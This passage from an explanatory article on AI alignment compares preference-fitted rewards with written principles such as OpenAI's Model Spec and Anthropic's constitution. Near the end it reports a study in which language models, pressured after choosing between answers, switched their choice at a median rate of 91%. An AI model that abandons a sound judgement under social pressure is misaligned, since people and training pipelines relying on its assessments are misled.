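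By contrast, a good assistant would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, leave hard choices to that person, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think fitted rewards are suitable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

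Pattison defends preference-based methods in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. He compares them to approaches to justice that try to reduce obvious wrongs without first describing a perfectly just society. Developers can compare two answers, correct the worse behaviour and repeat, even if nobody can say what an ideal chatbot would do. This is a good reply to demands for a complete theory, but it works less well for the painkiller example. There, each round of comparisons would favour leaving out the warning unless somebody decides that serious harm to a minority outweighs a small benefit to the majority.

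Another reply is that choosing norms still requires combining people's preferences about them, because people disagree about how an assistant should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest looking for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, which would protect the 49% better than a vote. But people can also disagree about what is reasonable. The two sides are closer than they seem, because choosing norms requires preferences and deciding which preferences count requires norms.

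### Written principles and fitted preferences

Large developers now use both. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, in 2024. It separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that users can change, so users' preferences count within limits the company sets. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise it mostly explains values and relies on the model's judgement.

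These documents affect training partly through comparisons. OpenAI said in 2024 that it intended the Model Spec as guidance for the people who produce its RLHF data. In Coyne's terms, that makes them raters who apply the company's standards. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads a written principle and judges which of two answers follows it better. The developer then fits a reward model to these judgements in the usual way. Anthropic says that Claude uses the 2026 constitution to rank possible answers, among other things.

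Using a language model as the rater reduces some of the noise. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and their judgements can also be unstable. Wu asked language models to choose between two answers and then pressured them to switch. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%.

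A written rule can settle the painkiller example by requiring warnings about serious harm, no matter how many users would rather not read them. That leaves open who should write the rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec. It changed some of the rules people disagreed with, but decided for itself which changes to adopt.
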